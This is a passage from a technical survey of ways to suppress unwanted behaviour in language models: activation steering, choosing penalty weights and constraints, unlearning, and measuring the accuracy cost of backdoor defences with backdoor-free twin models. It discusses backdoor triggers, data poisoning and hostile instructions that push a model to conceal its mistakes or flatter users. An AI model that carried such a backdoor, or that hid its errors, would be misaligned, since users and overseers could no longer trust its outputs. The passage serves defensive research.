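The obvious difference between the two studies is steering strength. Sprejer and colleagues used the vendor's default setting throughout and acknowledge that a lower strength might have done less harm, whereas Raj discarded any strength that noticeably reduced performance on the protected benchmarks.

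Strength probably isn't the whole explanation, though. In *FaithSteer-BENCH*, Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) chose each method's strength for maximum control, with no limit on how much capability could be lost. Contrastive addition still reduced accuracy only a little on most of their Llama tests, all of which were multiple-choice. (Vectors based on principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, did more damage.) The models in Sprejer and colleagues' study had to write out their reasoning while steered, and a response without a properly marked answer counted as wrong. Raj's average loss of ten points on GSM8K, which also requires written solutions, is close to the twelve points that the larger Llama lost. The conflict between the two studies may therefore be smaller than their headline results suggest.

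Accuracy also depends on the requested behaviour. With Auto Steer, the smaller Llama scored 60.8% when steered to be concise and 24.7% when steered to be educational. Many of these styles require the model to add something to its answer, which could interfere with reasoning more than suppressing a habit would. Neither study varied steering strength, vector type, task format and behaviour separately, so how much each contributed is unknown.

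### Sparing other directions

Plain addition moves activations along the steering vector regardless of what else uses that direction. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, put a number on the interference:

collateral damage = (x′ − x)ᵀ Σ (x′ − x)

where Σ is the average of h × hᵀ over activations h from ordinary text. Written out, this is the average squared dot product between the shift and an ordinary activation, so moving along a heavily used direction costs more. If ordinary activations typically have size 3 along one direction and size 1 along another, a shift of one unit costs 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. On one Qwen model, accuracy on six benchmarks fell almost in step with this measure.

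The steering method COAST keeps the activation's length constant and fixes how closely it must align with the steering direction. Among the activations that meet both conditions, it searches for the one with the least collateral damage. Across four models, accuracy was up to 20% better than with plain addition of the steering direction at the same steering success.

Most of that gain seems to come from keeping the length constant. A simple rotation does this too, without using Σ, and its average accuracy was within 0.4 points of COAST's on every model and slightly higher on two of the four. Rotation is also quicker to compute, so it makes sense to try it first.

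Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, make the same kind of trade-off for individual neurons. They multiply each neuron's activation by its own factor:

factor for neuron j = 1 + c × gⱼ / (Fⱼ + δ)

The benefit gⱼ measures how much turning the neuron up would make wanted words more likely or unwanted words less likely. Fⱼ measures how sensitive the model's output on ordinary text is to that neuron. The constant δ prevents extreme changes when Fⱼ is close to zero, and c is set by a limit on the estimated KL divergence. If two neurons have the same benefit but denominators of 1 and 4, the second changes a quarter as much as the first.

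On Qwen3-4B, this method cut the share of prompts with toxic continuations from 19.17% to 1.00% with no loss in average capability. It also cut the success rate of attacks with harmful requests from 15.50% to 1.75%, with a loss of 1.11 points in average capability. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut the hallucination rate on TruthfulQA from 17.75% to 0.75%, with a loss of 0.06 points. Another method cut that rate to 0.25%, but average capability fell by 17.42 points.

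That last comparison favours the new method, because Wu and colleagues show each steering method at the strength that affects the behaviour most. The rival might have lost far less at a strength that gave the same hallucination rate of 0.75%. They test the cost term better by comparing the full method with a version that ignores Fⱼ and scales every neuron in a selected group by the same amount. On Llama 3, the two versions suppressed harmful responses about equally, but the one without the cost term lost 8.56 points of capability, while the full method lost 3.56.

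The method works best when particular words mark the behaviour, as insults do. It reduced hallucination on Qwen only modestly, and none of the competing methods did much better. It multiplies the factors into the weights. This adds no delay at run time, but the developer has to keep the original weights to undo the change.

### Steering only when activations stray

Another way to limit the damage is to leave most activations unchanged. Some methods apply or withhold steering for a whole prompt. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes one of them, CAST, which steers towards refusal only when the activations match a chosen condition.

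Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, decide separately for every token. They train a simple classifier to distinguish activations from honest and dishonest responses, which gives them a direction and a threshold m. A token's position ρ is how far its activation lies along that direction. Tokens at or above the threshold stay unchanged. For the rest, target steering moves ρ to one fixed value far on the honest side (36 standard deviations above the average honest response in the honesty test below), while mirror steering moves it by

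2α × (m − ρ)

The correction is proportional to the token's distance from m. With α at 1 and m at 2, for example, a token at 1.8 moves to 2.2, and a token at −1 moves to 5.

The steering test used Llama-3.3-70B with hostile instructions that told the model either to conceal a mistake it had made or to be dismissive of distressed users. Another model scored its honesty and compassion from 0 to 100. Changes in MMLU accuracy are relative to the model's 82.2% without steering.

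| Method | Honesty | MMLU change (points) | Compassion | MMLU change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, normal instructions | 93 | – | 81 | – |
| None, hostile instructions | 24 | – | 25 | – |
| Same shift for every token | 75 | −13 | 78 | −7 |
| Target steering | 77 | −16 | 75 | −4 |
| Mirror steering | 62 | −3 | 71 | 0 |

Target steering failed to protect accuracy in the honesty test because the activations for many ordinary questions already lay near or below the threshold, so the method corrected them as if they were dishonest. This did not happen on a Qwen model. A developer can check for the problem in advance by measuring how much ordinary text has activations below the threshold.

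Mirror steering preserved the most accuracy but had the weakest effect on both behaviours. A smaller uniform shift would presumably also have reduced accuracy by less than 13 points, so it would be fairer to compare the methods at equal levels of honesty. Selective steering had a further advantage in long conversations, where the uniform shift made the model repeat itself more.

Steering only the response was much less effective. Honesty under target steering reached 42, compared with 77 when the method also steered the hostile instructions in the prompt. *GAPS* (2026) steers more selectively, choosing which numbers within an activation to change as well as which tokens to steer.

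### When steering is worth using

Steering needs no retraining, and Herbster and colleagues built each vector from only 50 training scenarios. They measured no slowdown from any of their three methods. A vector can also remain effective after later changes to the model. After they fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, it scored 46.2% on a standard honesty test, and target steering with the original model's vector raised the score to 79.4%.

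The main argument against steering is that a good prompt often works as well. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma models. No activation-steering method was more effective than the best prompting method without causing more side effects overall, and side effects generally grew with steering strength. Their tests measured how well each method introduced a concept, so they are only indirect evidence about suppression. Unlike prompting, though, steering has an adjustable strength, and Yang and colleagues found that increasing it could produce stronger effects than prompting did. A prompt is also of little use when an attacker controls the instructions, as in Herbster and colleagues' tests.

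Steering requires access to a model's activations, which ordinary commercial interfaces don't provide. It also requires a new search for the best layer to steer in each model. In Raj's experiment, the best layers were 11 to 13 of 32 for Llama 2, but 17 to 19 of 28 for Qwen.

Changing the prompt can also weaken the effect of steering. On a hallucination test with Llama 2, Ding and colleagues raised the control score from 0.59 to 0.78 with contrastive addition, but the score fell to 0.67 when the prompt gave the model a role to play. In *STR* (2026), steering left general abilities and ordinary refusals intact but made the model easier to attack with adversarial prompts. Lee's sycophancy result, in which the model stopped abandoning right answers but also nearly stopped correcting wrong ones, came from steering too. Ma and colleagues made only small gains by orthogonalising the vectors.

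For most developers, it makes sense to try a prompt first and to steer if the prompt is too weak or too easy to override. Raj's procedure is a good way to choose the setting, as long as the protected tests include some tasks with long written answers.

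## Setting the strength of the suppression term

The developer chooses λ in the general objective, task loss + λ × suppression loss. A model small enough to solve by hand shows the effect of this choice.

Let a single number, w, describe how strongly a model relies on a cue, such as a user's guess. The task loss is (w − 0.8)², so the model does its work best when w is 0.8. The suppression loss is w², which pulls w towards zero. Training minimises

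(w − 0.8)² + λw²

At the minimum the derivative, 2(w − 0.8) + 2λw, equals zero, which gives

w = 0.8 / (1 + λ)

| λ | Reliance on the cue, w | Suppression loss, w² | Task loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 9 | 0.08 | 0.006 | 0.52 |

Reducing the reliance from 0.8 to 0.4 raises task loss by 0.16. Halving it again, to 0.2, removes only half as much reliance but adds another 0.20 to the task loss.

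At the optimum, λ is the rate at which task loss rises as suppression loss falls. When λ is 3, for example, the suppression loss w² is 0.04. Lowering w² by a further 0.01 would raise the task loss from 0.36 to about 0.393, or roughly three units of task loss for each unit of suppression loss. Training stops when further suppression would raise the task loss by more than λ times the reduction in suppression loss. Few developers could say in advance what this rate should be, because neither loss is measured in anything a user would notice.

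The effect of a given λ also depends on how the code computes the losses. If it sums the task loss over ten examples instead of averaging it, the task loss becomes ten times larger, and a λ of 3 gives w = 8/13, or 0.62, instead of 0.20. A λ copied from another project may therefore have quite a different effect.

The formula also suggests trying values of λ spaced by factors of ten. Going from a λ of 0.01 to 0.02 hardly changes w, and neither does going from 100 to 101. The values 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 give reliances of 0.79, 0.73, 0.40, 0.07 and 0.01, which cover nearly the whole range. With five evenly spaced values from 0 to 100, four runs would have a reliance of 0.03 or less.

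### What a fixed weight can miss

In the toy model, every level of reliance between 0 and 0.8 is the best choice for some λ. This may not hold for real models. Suppose training can produce three candidate models. The leak is how often a model still shows the target behaviour, and the error is how often it gets ordinary tasks wrong. The total is error + λ × leak.

| Model | Leak | Error | Total at λ = 0.4 | Total at λ = 0.5 | Total at λ = 0.6 |
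|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

Model A has the lowest total when λ is below 0.5, and model C does when λ is above 0.5. Model B never has the lowest total, because its total is lower than A's only when λ is above 0.6 and lower than C's only when λ is below 0.3. A developer who raises λ, even in very small steps, will see the leak jump from 0.40 to 0.10 and may conclude that no model has a leak between those values.

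The rule "least error with a leak of at most 0.20" does select B. It excludes A, and B makes fewer errors than C.

On a plot of error against leak, B lies just above the straight line from A to C, which passes through an error of 0.20 at a leak of 0.20. A weighted sum can never select a point above such a line. Excluding B is reasonable in one sense, because sending a random third of requests to A and the rest to C would give an average leak and an average error of 0.20 each, slightly better than B. But a third of the requests would then go to a model that leaks 40% of the time, which most developers would not accept.

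A sudden jump between neighbouring values of λ is a reason to look for intermediate models by other means, such as a constraint or an earlier stopping point. The reward penalty in *HACKTRACE* produced such a jump between λ = 0.5 and λ = 1.

### A sweep on a real model

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a small sweep in *Erase or Hide?*, a study of unlearning. They argue that common unlearning methods tend to hide an answer without erasing it. The neurons that support the answer stay active, while other neurons come to suppress it. A little more training can disrupt the suppressing neurons and bring the answer back. The study therefore adds a penalty when neurons suppress the answer more strongly than they did before unlearning. λ is the weight on that penalty, and a separate loss trains the model to forget.

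λ was tested at 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 1 on facts about celebrities. To see how easily the forgetting could be reversed, each model was retrained on 10% or 30% of the forgotten facts and tested on the rest. At 0.0001, the forgotten facts came back easily. Values of 0.001 and 0.01 made them harder to recover, but at 0.01 accuracy fell on facts outside the training data that the model should have kept. At 1, accuracy also fell on the retain set used in training, and training no longer converged properly.

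The first losses were on retained facts that were not used in training, so those are the ones to watch when raising λ. A developer who monitored only the retain set used in training would have seen nothing wrong at λ = 0.01.

Yang and colleagues chose λ = 0.001 for the celebrity facts. With that setting, Llama-3.2-3B was retrained on a tenth of the forgotten facts and recovered 14.8% of the rest, compared with 48.1% for gradient difference. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they chose λ using the same attacks and test questions as in the reported results. For TOFU, a benchmark of invented authors, they used 0.0001, which had been too weak for the celebrity facts. The two highest values in the sweep differ by a factor of 100, so it doesn't show where performance on the retain set began to fall.

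### Constrained training, step by step

Most developers can state a limit more easily than an exchange rate. They may know that accuracy can't fall by more than a point, or that a model may recite a text at most once in a thousand attempts. Constrained training starts from the limit and finds the weight automatically:

1. Choose a limit for one of the two losses. Training will minimise the other.
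2. Take a training step on the weighted sum, using the current weight.
3. Measure the limited loss. If it is above the limit, raise the weight in proportion to the excess. If it is below, lower the weight, but never below zero.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until training ends.

The weight is now a Lagrange multiplier, and its update is

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (limited loss − limit))

where η is a step size. In the toy model, suppose the developer limits w² to 0.04 and sets η to 10. Training starts with λ at 0 and w² at 0.64, which is 0.60 too high, so λ rises to 6. The best w is then 0.11 and w² is 0.013. That is 0.027 below the limit, so λ falls to 5.73. It keeps falling, more and more slowly, until it reaches 3, where w² is exactly 0.04. The developer never had to guess that 3 was the right weight.

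This procedure still minimises a weighted sum at every step, so it doesn't automatically solve the problem of the three models. With the leak limited to 0.20, λ would rise while A was the best choice, pass 0.5, switch to C, fall again and switch back. A common remedy is the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a squared penalty for exceeding the limit:

error + λr + (ρ/2) × max(0, r)²

Here r is the leak minus 0.20, and ρ sets the size of the squared penalty. With λ at 0.2 and ρ at 5, the totals are 0.24 for A, 0.22 for B and 0.23 for C, so training selects B. B meets the limit exactly, so λ stays at 0.2.

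### A limit on the damage

*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method, which later papers call PDU, that minimises the forget loss while keeping the retain loss below a limit. A natural limit is the original model's retain loss plus some percentage. As in the general unlearning formula, the multiplier applies to the retain loss. PDU keeps the multiplier fixed for an initial period and then updates it after every batch.

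A good reason to prefer a constraint on the retain loss to a fixed weight is that this loss is already low when unlearning starts and only needs to stay low. Minimising a weighted sum continues to push the retain loss down, which can overfit the retain set and interfere with forgetting. Under a constraint, the multiplier can fall to zero while the retain loss is acceptable, so that training optimises only for forgetting.

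On TOFU, with a tenth of the authors to forget, PDU scored 0.91 for forgetting and 0.68 for general usefulness on Llama-3.2-3B, while negative preference optimisation scored 0.68 and 0.51. But Entesari and colleagues ran every competing method with a weight of 1, so the results don't show how PDU compares with a well-chosen fixed weight. They also used a new forget loss, which makes it hard to tell how much the constraint contributed.

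Limiting retain loss also does not limit how much accuracy the model loses. On the BBC news test, PDU lowered the retained-knowledge score of Llama-2-7B from 0.56 to 0.40, despite its constraint on retain loss. Developers normally express the capability budget ε in percentage points of accuracy, so they still have to measure accuracy and adjust the loss limit until it keeps the drop in accuracy within ε.

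Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, kept the limit on retain loss but changed how the multiplier moves. With PDU's update, they observed repeated swings. The multiplier falls while the retain loss is low, forgetting then does damage, the multiplier rises, and the cycle starts again. BLADE uses an augmented Lagrangian and lowers the multiplier more slowly than it raises it:

if the retain loss is above the limit: new λ = λ + ρ × |r|

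if it is at or below the limit: new λ = λ − 0.1 × ρ × |r|

where r is the retain loss minus the limit. With ρ at 0.1, exceeding the limit by 0.5 raises λ by 0.05, and it takes ten steps at 0.5 below the limit to undo the increase. (The paper calls the increase permanent, but the formula lets it fade.) BLADE also takes three training steps on retain data before each forgetting step, and it trains only a small add-on to the weights.

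The table compares the two methods on a score from 0 to 1 that combines forgetting and retention. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

| Test | PDU | BLADE |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 1% of authors, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.808 |
| TOFU, 10% of authors, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.797 | 0.803 |
| TOFU, 1% of authors, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.742 | 0.846 |
| TOFU, 10% of authors, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.857 | 0.836 |
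| Harry Potter novels, Llama-2-7B | 0.600 | 0.818 |
| BBC news, Llama-2-7B | 0.577 | 0.544 |

BLADE did much better on the novels and when there were few authors to forget, while PDU did slightly better on news and on the larger TOFU task with the larger model. But PDU's score on news fell to 0.005 when the forget set was four times as large, and to 0.02 after two forgetting requests in a row. BLADE stayed above 0.52 in all of these tests.

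It is less clear that the asymmetric update is responsible. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues varied the rate of decrease from 0.01 to 1, where 1 makes the update symmetric, and the combined score changed by no more than 0.07 on any of their three benchmarks. Removing the constraint by setting the weight on retain loss in the forgetting step to zero lowered the score on the novels from 0.823 to 0.233. This shows that the forgetting step needs some weight on retain loss, but it provides little evidence about whether that weight has to adapt.

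The limit needed tuning as well. BLADE sets it as a multiple of the model's own retain loss early in training. The multiple was 0.85 on TOFU, so the retain loss had to fall, and 3.2 on the other benchmarks, where it could more than triple. According to the paper, setting the limit this way makes manual calibration unnecessary, but choosing such different multiples is the same kind of work as choosing λ.

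### A limit on the behaviour

A developer can also constrain the forgetting and minimise the damage. Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, minimise the retain loss while requiring the model's ordinary loss on the forget set to reach a threshold. The multiplier now belongs to the forgetting term:

new λ = max(0, λ + μ × (threshold − loss on the forget set))

where μ is a step size. While the model still predicts the forget set too well, λ rises and training forgets harder. Once the loss exceeds the threshold, λ falls, and if it reaches zero, forgetting switches off and only the retain training continues. With PDU, forgetting never switches off in this way, so training can keep using whatever damage the limit allows even after the model has forgotten enough.

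SAUL also computes each gradient at slightly shifted weights, so that small later changes to the model are less likely to undo the result. Choi and colleagues compared SAUL with PDU on TOFU, using Llama-3.2-1B, and had a language model judge whether each answer was right. In the table, "still known" is the share of forget-set questions that Llama answered correctly, and "kept" combines its accuracy on questions about other invented authors, real authors and world facts.

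| Authors to forget | Questions | PDU: still known | PDU: kept | SAUL: still known | SAUL: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Original wording | 8.3% | 66.2 | 1% or less | 72.8 |
| 1% | Reworded | 36.7% | 56.1 | 1.5% | 62.9 |
| 10% | Original wording | 0.9% | 77.1 | 0.3% | 76.9 |
| 10% | Reworded | 1.3% | 66.2 | 1.5% | 66.0 |

SAUL was clearly better than PDU on the small task, where much of what PDU seemed to have removed came back when the questions were reworded. The two methods performed equally well on the larger task. BLADE's advantage over PDU on the same small model was also large at 1% and almost nothing at 10%. PDU may be weak when the forget set is very small, regardless of which loss the other method constrains.

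Nobody has compared SAUL and BLADE directly, but both papers report results for Llama-2-7B on the Harry Potter novels. The retained-knowledge score was 64 with BLADE and 48 with SAUL. SAUL also removed more knowledge of the novels, with a score of 0.8 on questions about them, compared with 8.9 for BLADE. Although SAUL is designed to stop at a limit, its score fell well below the target of about 5 that Choi and colleagues had set.

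The best evidence for constraints comes from a simpler experiment in the same paper. Choi and colleagues added only the multiplier update to three existing methods and compared each method with and without it at similar levels of forgetting. With 1% of authors to forget, the "kept" score rose modestly for all three methods, from 61.9 to 64.8, from 62.6 to 67.1 and from 55.2 to 57.6. However, the published settings for the original versions don't include a weight between the two losses, so tuning such a weight might have produced some of the same gains.

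None of the three papers compares its method with a thorough sweep of fixed weights. On the small TOFU model, one BLADE run took 12.8 minutes and one gradient difference run took 2.2 minutes, so a developer could try five fixed weights in the time of a single BLADE run. A sweep is a reasonable place to start, and a constraint is most useful when the sweep skips the region of interest or when the same procedure has to handle many requests without supervision.

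Which loss to limit depends on which requirement is firm. If a court order or safety policy fixes how much of the behaviour may remain, the developer should limit the behaviour and minimise the damage to accuracy. If the model must keep a certain accuracy to be worth deploying, the developer should limit the damage instead. If both requirements are firm, there may be no model that meets them, and neither method will show this directly. The usual sign is a multiplier that keeps rising while its loss stays above the limit.

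### When to stop

Training time also affects the strength of suppression. The same λ can leave a behaviour almost untouched after one pass through the data and ruin the model after ten. Many projects train for a fixed time, save copies of the model along the way and choose one afterwards, which takes storage and repeated testing.

An alternative is to stop training when the model does no better than guessing. Yang and colleagues stopped when accuracy on three-option questions about the facts to be forgotten fell to 33%. For TOFU's free-form answers, they randomly paired questions with wrong answers, measured how much the wording of each wrong answer overlapped with that of the right one, and used the average overlap, 0.197, as the threshold.

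Aiming for zero accuracy would be a mistake on multiple-choice questions, because a model has to identify the right answer to avoid it every time. Yang and colleagues found signs of this in a model trained with gradient difference. When they used its intermediate activations to choose between the right answer and a wrong one, some layers gave the right answer only about 20% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

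A retrained model, if one exists, can provide a better target. In Toufikuzzaman and colleagues' tests with 1% of TOFU's authors, answers from a model that had never seen those authors still had a word-overlap score of 0.41 with the true answers. BLADE lowered the score to 0.04, and Choi and colleagues tuned their methods to reach about 0.03. Both suppressed the answers much more than removing the data's influence requires. Their combined scores increase with this extra suppression, and BLADE's 0.808 on that task is well above the retrained model's 0.655.

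BLADE ends training when the forget loss has almost stopped changing, rather than when it reaches a target. This saves time, but the loss can stop changing either because the model has forgotten enough or because training is stuck. BLADE also drops each token from the forget loss once the model's uncertainty about that token reaches 70% of the maximum possible.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang, 2026) presents MASC, a method that builds a target into training. At each position in a forget-set text, MASC compares the probability of the original next token with those of the model's most likely alternatives. Suppose the original token has a probability of 0.3 and the top three alternatives have 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The original token's share of the total is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If the developer has set the maximum share at 0.5, the token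 passes. Training ends when the average proportion of failing tokens is low enough.

The rule guarantees that if at least 18 of the 20 tokens in a text pass at 0.5, the model's probability of reproducing the whole text exactly is at most 0.5¹⁸, about four in a million. This guarantee applies to each text separately, but the stopping rule averages over the forget set. With an allowed failure rate of 10%, training could stop when nine texts pass at every token and a tenth fails at every token, and the guarantee would not cover the tenth. It also doesn't cover paraphrases. A developer using this rule should check the worst text as well as the average.

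Di Gennaro and colleagues report that MASC achieves trade-offs comparable to those of existing methods in much less time. However, its stopping test uses only the forget set. A KL divergence penalty is meant to preserve the retained behaviour during training, but the test does not check whether it does.

### A procedure for choosing the strength

The following procedure works for a fixed weight, and most of it applies equally to choosing the limit in a constrained method.

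1. Write down the capability budget ε and the highest acceptable frequency of the target behaviour before training anything. Otherwise the results will tend to decide what counts as acceptable.
2. Divide the held-out inputs into validation data, for choosing λ, and test data, for use once at the end. Put different facts, cues or tasks in the two sets.
3. Run a sweep with λ spaced by factors of ten, for example from 0.001 to 100. Include a run with λ at zero, which shows how much of any change comes from the extra training alone. If the best values lie at one end of the range, extend it.
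4. Add values between the two most promising neighbours, spaced by factors of two or three. If the behaviour still jumps from too frequent to fully suppressed at a large cost, try earlier stopping points or a constraint with a squared penalty.
5. Repeat the best few settings with three to five random seeds. A single run can be badly misleading. On reworded TOFU questions, SAUL without its multiplier averaged 51 over five runs with a standard deviation of 16, while the full method averaged 63 with a standard deviation of 2.
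6. On the validation data, discard every setting that breaks either limit, allowing for uncertainty in the measurements as Raj's steering procedure does. From the rest, choose the one with the highest task accuracy. If the deployed model will come from a single run, check that run separately, because an acceptable average can include an unacceptable model.
7. Test the chosen model once on the test data, and report that result even if it is disappointing.

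The last step matters because choosing the best of many results favours lucky ones. With an accuracy near 60% and 2,400 questions, the standard error is one percentage point. If ten settings were equally good and their measurement errors were independent, the best of them would appear about 1.5 points better than it really was, which is enough to hide an accuracy loss that exceeds a one-point limit. This overstatement is usually smaller when all the settings are tested on the same questions. If the model fails the final test and the developer readjusts λ, the old test data become validation data, and the next final test needs new questions.

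## Measuring what the suppression cost

Suppose a model scores 92% on its ordinary tasks before a developer removes a behaviour and 90% afterwards. The two-point drop is the usual measure of the trade-off, and the right one for deciding whether to replace the old model with the new one. But it doesn't show how much of the loss came from removing the behaviour. The same procedure might have lowered the accuracy of a model that never had the behaviour, or the old model might have been badly trained and therefore a poor baseline.

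### A twin that never had the behaviour

Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026), in *TARE*, examined this problem for backdoors, in which a hidden trigger sets off an attacker's chosen response. They trained pairs of image classifiers with the same settings and random seed, but put the trigger in the training pictures of only one. They then ran the same removal procedure, or defence, on both. They call the twin's loss the tare, after the weight of the container that a scale subtracts. With invented figures, the four measurements might be:

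| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | 92% | 90% | 2 points (the reported cost) |
| Twin | 94% | 91% | 3 points (the tare) |
| Twin's lead | 2 points | 1 point | |

The defence lowers the twin's accuracy by 3 points, although the twin has no backdoor to remove. Two ways of calculating how much the backdoor added to the accuracy loss give different results here. Subtracting the twin's loss from the backdoored model's loss gives 2 − 3, or −1 point. Subtracting the backdoored model's accuracy after the defence from the twin's gives 91 − 90, or +1 point. The results differ by 2 points because the twin was 2 points more accurate before the defence.

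Xu and colleagues ran eight defences from BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defences, against BadNets, an attack triggered by a small patch in the picture. The table shows average losses in percentage points over eleven pairs of models (eight for Neural Cleanse).

| Defence | Loss for the backdoored model | Loss for the twin |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 |
| NAD (distillation) | 2.10 | 0.33 |
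| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Neural Cleanse (reconstructing the trigger) | 1.53 | 1.31 |
| ANP (masking neurons) | 6.50 | 2.49 |
| SAU (unlearning) | 1.39 | 2.70 |
| I-BAU (unlearning) | 3.85 | 5.70 |
| ABL (unlearning) | 9.39 | 33.2 |

Seven of the eight defences lowered the backdoor-free twin's accuracy by between 0.13 and 5.70 points. The eighth, ABL, ruined it. ABL finds suspicious training examples and unlearns them, and because the twin's data had almost none, it unlearned good data. SAU and I-BAU lowered the twin's accuracy more than the backdoored model's. The 0.13-point loss from fine-tuning may not be a real effect. BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poisoning rate of zero, so these twins trained on 50,000 pictures that included ten with the trigger, too few to install the backdoor. When the training data had no such pictures, the loss from fine-tuning was 0.07 points, which is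 not clearly above zero.

The figure for ANP is probably too low. BackdoorBench sets how much ANP prunes by checking the attack success rate on the test set, which a real defender could not do. With a rule a defender could use, the twin's loss rose from 2.49 to 6.44 points.

A developer who merely suspects a backdoor needs both columns. If p is the probability that the model has one, the expected cost of running a defence is

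(1 − p) × twin's loss + p × backdoored model's loss

SAU has a lower cost than NAD on a model known to have the BadNets backdoor, but NAD has the lower expected cost unless the probability p that the model has the backdoor is above 77%. Xu and colleagues found four such reversals for BadNets, but no statistically significant ones for the two other attacks they checked.

### Settings that change the apparent cost

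Training normally ends with a falling learning rate (smaller and smaller steps), which usually improves final accuracy. For three of BackdoorBench's sixteen attacks, the first reduction is scheduled after 100 passes through the data, when training stops, so it never takes effect. One of the three is WaNet, which uses a slight warping of the picture as its trigger. Xu and colleagues swapped the learning-rate schedules of WaNet and BadNets, then measured the average accuracy loss that fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD caused in the resulting models.

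| Attack settings used for the twin | Learning rate | Accuracy before | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet, as supplied | Never falls | 91.50% | −1.84 points |
| WaNet, changed | Falls | 94.18% | +0.78 points |
| BadNets, as supplied | Falls | 93.71% | +0.50 points |
| BadNets, changed | Never falls | 91.09% | −2.08 points |

A negative loss means that accuracy rose. As the researchers had predicted, whether a model gained or lost accuracy depended on the learning rate, not the attack. The twins started up to 3.1 points apart, but each defence brought them within 0.7 points of each other. All three defences involve further training on clean images, which improved the undertrained twins and slightly harmed the others.

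Of 48 papers on backdoor defences that Xu and colleagues read in full, two relied on these undertrained models to claim no accuracy loss. One of them, on the TSBD defence, reported an average accuracy of 91.70%, against 91.34% for the undefended models. When its code was rerun on WaNet twins, accuracy rose by 1.11 points with the supplied setting and fell by 2.59 points with the corrected one. A language-model developer could make the same mistake by mixing ordinary task data into the suppression training of an undertrained model. The run with λ at zero, recommended earlier for choosing the suppression strength, would reveal the mistake.

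The drop in accuracy also depends on how much clean data the defender has. Fine-pruning deletes the least active parts of a network and then retrains what is left. On models without a backdoor, it lowered accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean training data, 2.17 points with 5%, 1.21 points with 20% and 0.28 points with all of it. Two papers could therefore report very different drops for the same defence. More data doesn't always help, though. With fine-tuning, the drop grew from 0.28 points at 1% to 1.06 at 10%, then disappeared at 100%, probably because more data also meant more training steps.

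Xu and colleagues could not reproduce the steady fall on a language model. Fine-tuning a backdoor-free Qwen2.5-7B on between 250 and 4,000 clean examples lowered its MMLU score by 7.5 to 14.4 points, with no trend across dataset sizes. They ran each size only once, and training was unstable, so the results are weak evidence about how clean data affects language models.

### What the twin cannot identify

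The twin's accuracy loss shows how a procedure affects a model without the behaviour. The rest of the reported loss may not be due to removing the behaviour, because the two models start at different accuracies. In the BadNets tests, the twin's starting accuracy was 2.06 points higher.

To test the effect of lower starting accuracy alone, Xu and colleagues weakened backdoor-free models in two ways. Mislabelling 3% of the training pictures lowered accuracy by 1.2 points, and leaving out a quarter of the pictures lowered it by 1.1. These models had no backdoor, so removing one could not have lowered their accuracy. Yet subtracting the twin's accuracy loss from theirs gave −0.65 points for the models with wrong labels and +0.25 points for those with missing data (the second is compatible with zero). The defences largely repaired the damage from wrong labels but not the damage from missing data.

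The backdoored models started with lower accuracy, and this damage could act like either wrong labels or missing data. For the seven defences other than ABL, the reported accuracy drop averaged 2.34 points and the twin's averaged 1.98, which leaves 15% of the reported drop for the backdoor. Correcting for the lower start raises that share to 64% in the wrong-label case and lowers it to −3% in the missing-data case. Xu and colleagues therefore recommend printing the twin's drop beside the reported drop without subtracting it.

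An exact twin also requires knowing which training examples caused the behaviour. An independently trained clean model can sometimes replace the twin. For the four most stable defences, this substitution changed the estimated loss by an average of 0.12 to 0.68 points, so it can be used to detect a loss of 2 points but not one of 0.13.

There may be no suitable twin for sycophancy, because base models already shift towards a claim in the prompt. The run with λ set to zero still shows the effect of extra training, but it does not show how the suppression examples would affect a model that was never sycophantic.

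### The baseline in unlearning

In unlearning, the natural comparison is a model retrained without the forget set, which is already the standard for judging forgetting. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (Cho, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) found that methods with nearly perfect scores on the usual measures did not produce models that matched the retrained one. Many of the models were further from it after unlearning than before.

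Retraining a model without the targeted data also shows how much accuracy loss is unavoidable. On TOFU, Xu and colleagues found that models retrained without the data on a tenth of the invented authors scored 0.82 points lower on general usefulness than models trained on all the data. The 95% interval for the loss ran from −1.17 to 2.81, so there may be no loss. Published losses for unlearning methods on TOFU range from −2 to 62 points. These figures come from separate studies with different settings, but the largest losses must be due mainly to the methods rather than the missing data.

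Researchers often compare usefulness with the original model rather than a retrained one. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, scale reasoning scores to the original's, and *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) sets a target of usefulness within 5 points of the original's. Su, Shah and Le (2026), in *PreUnlearn*, also use the original, and note that retraining is typically impractical. That is a good reason for a large deployed model but a weak one on TOFU, where a retrained model is usually already available for judging forgetting.

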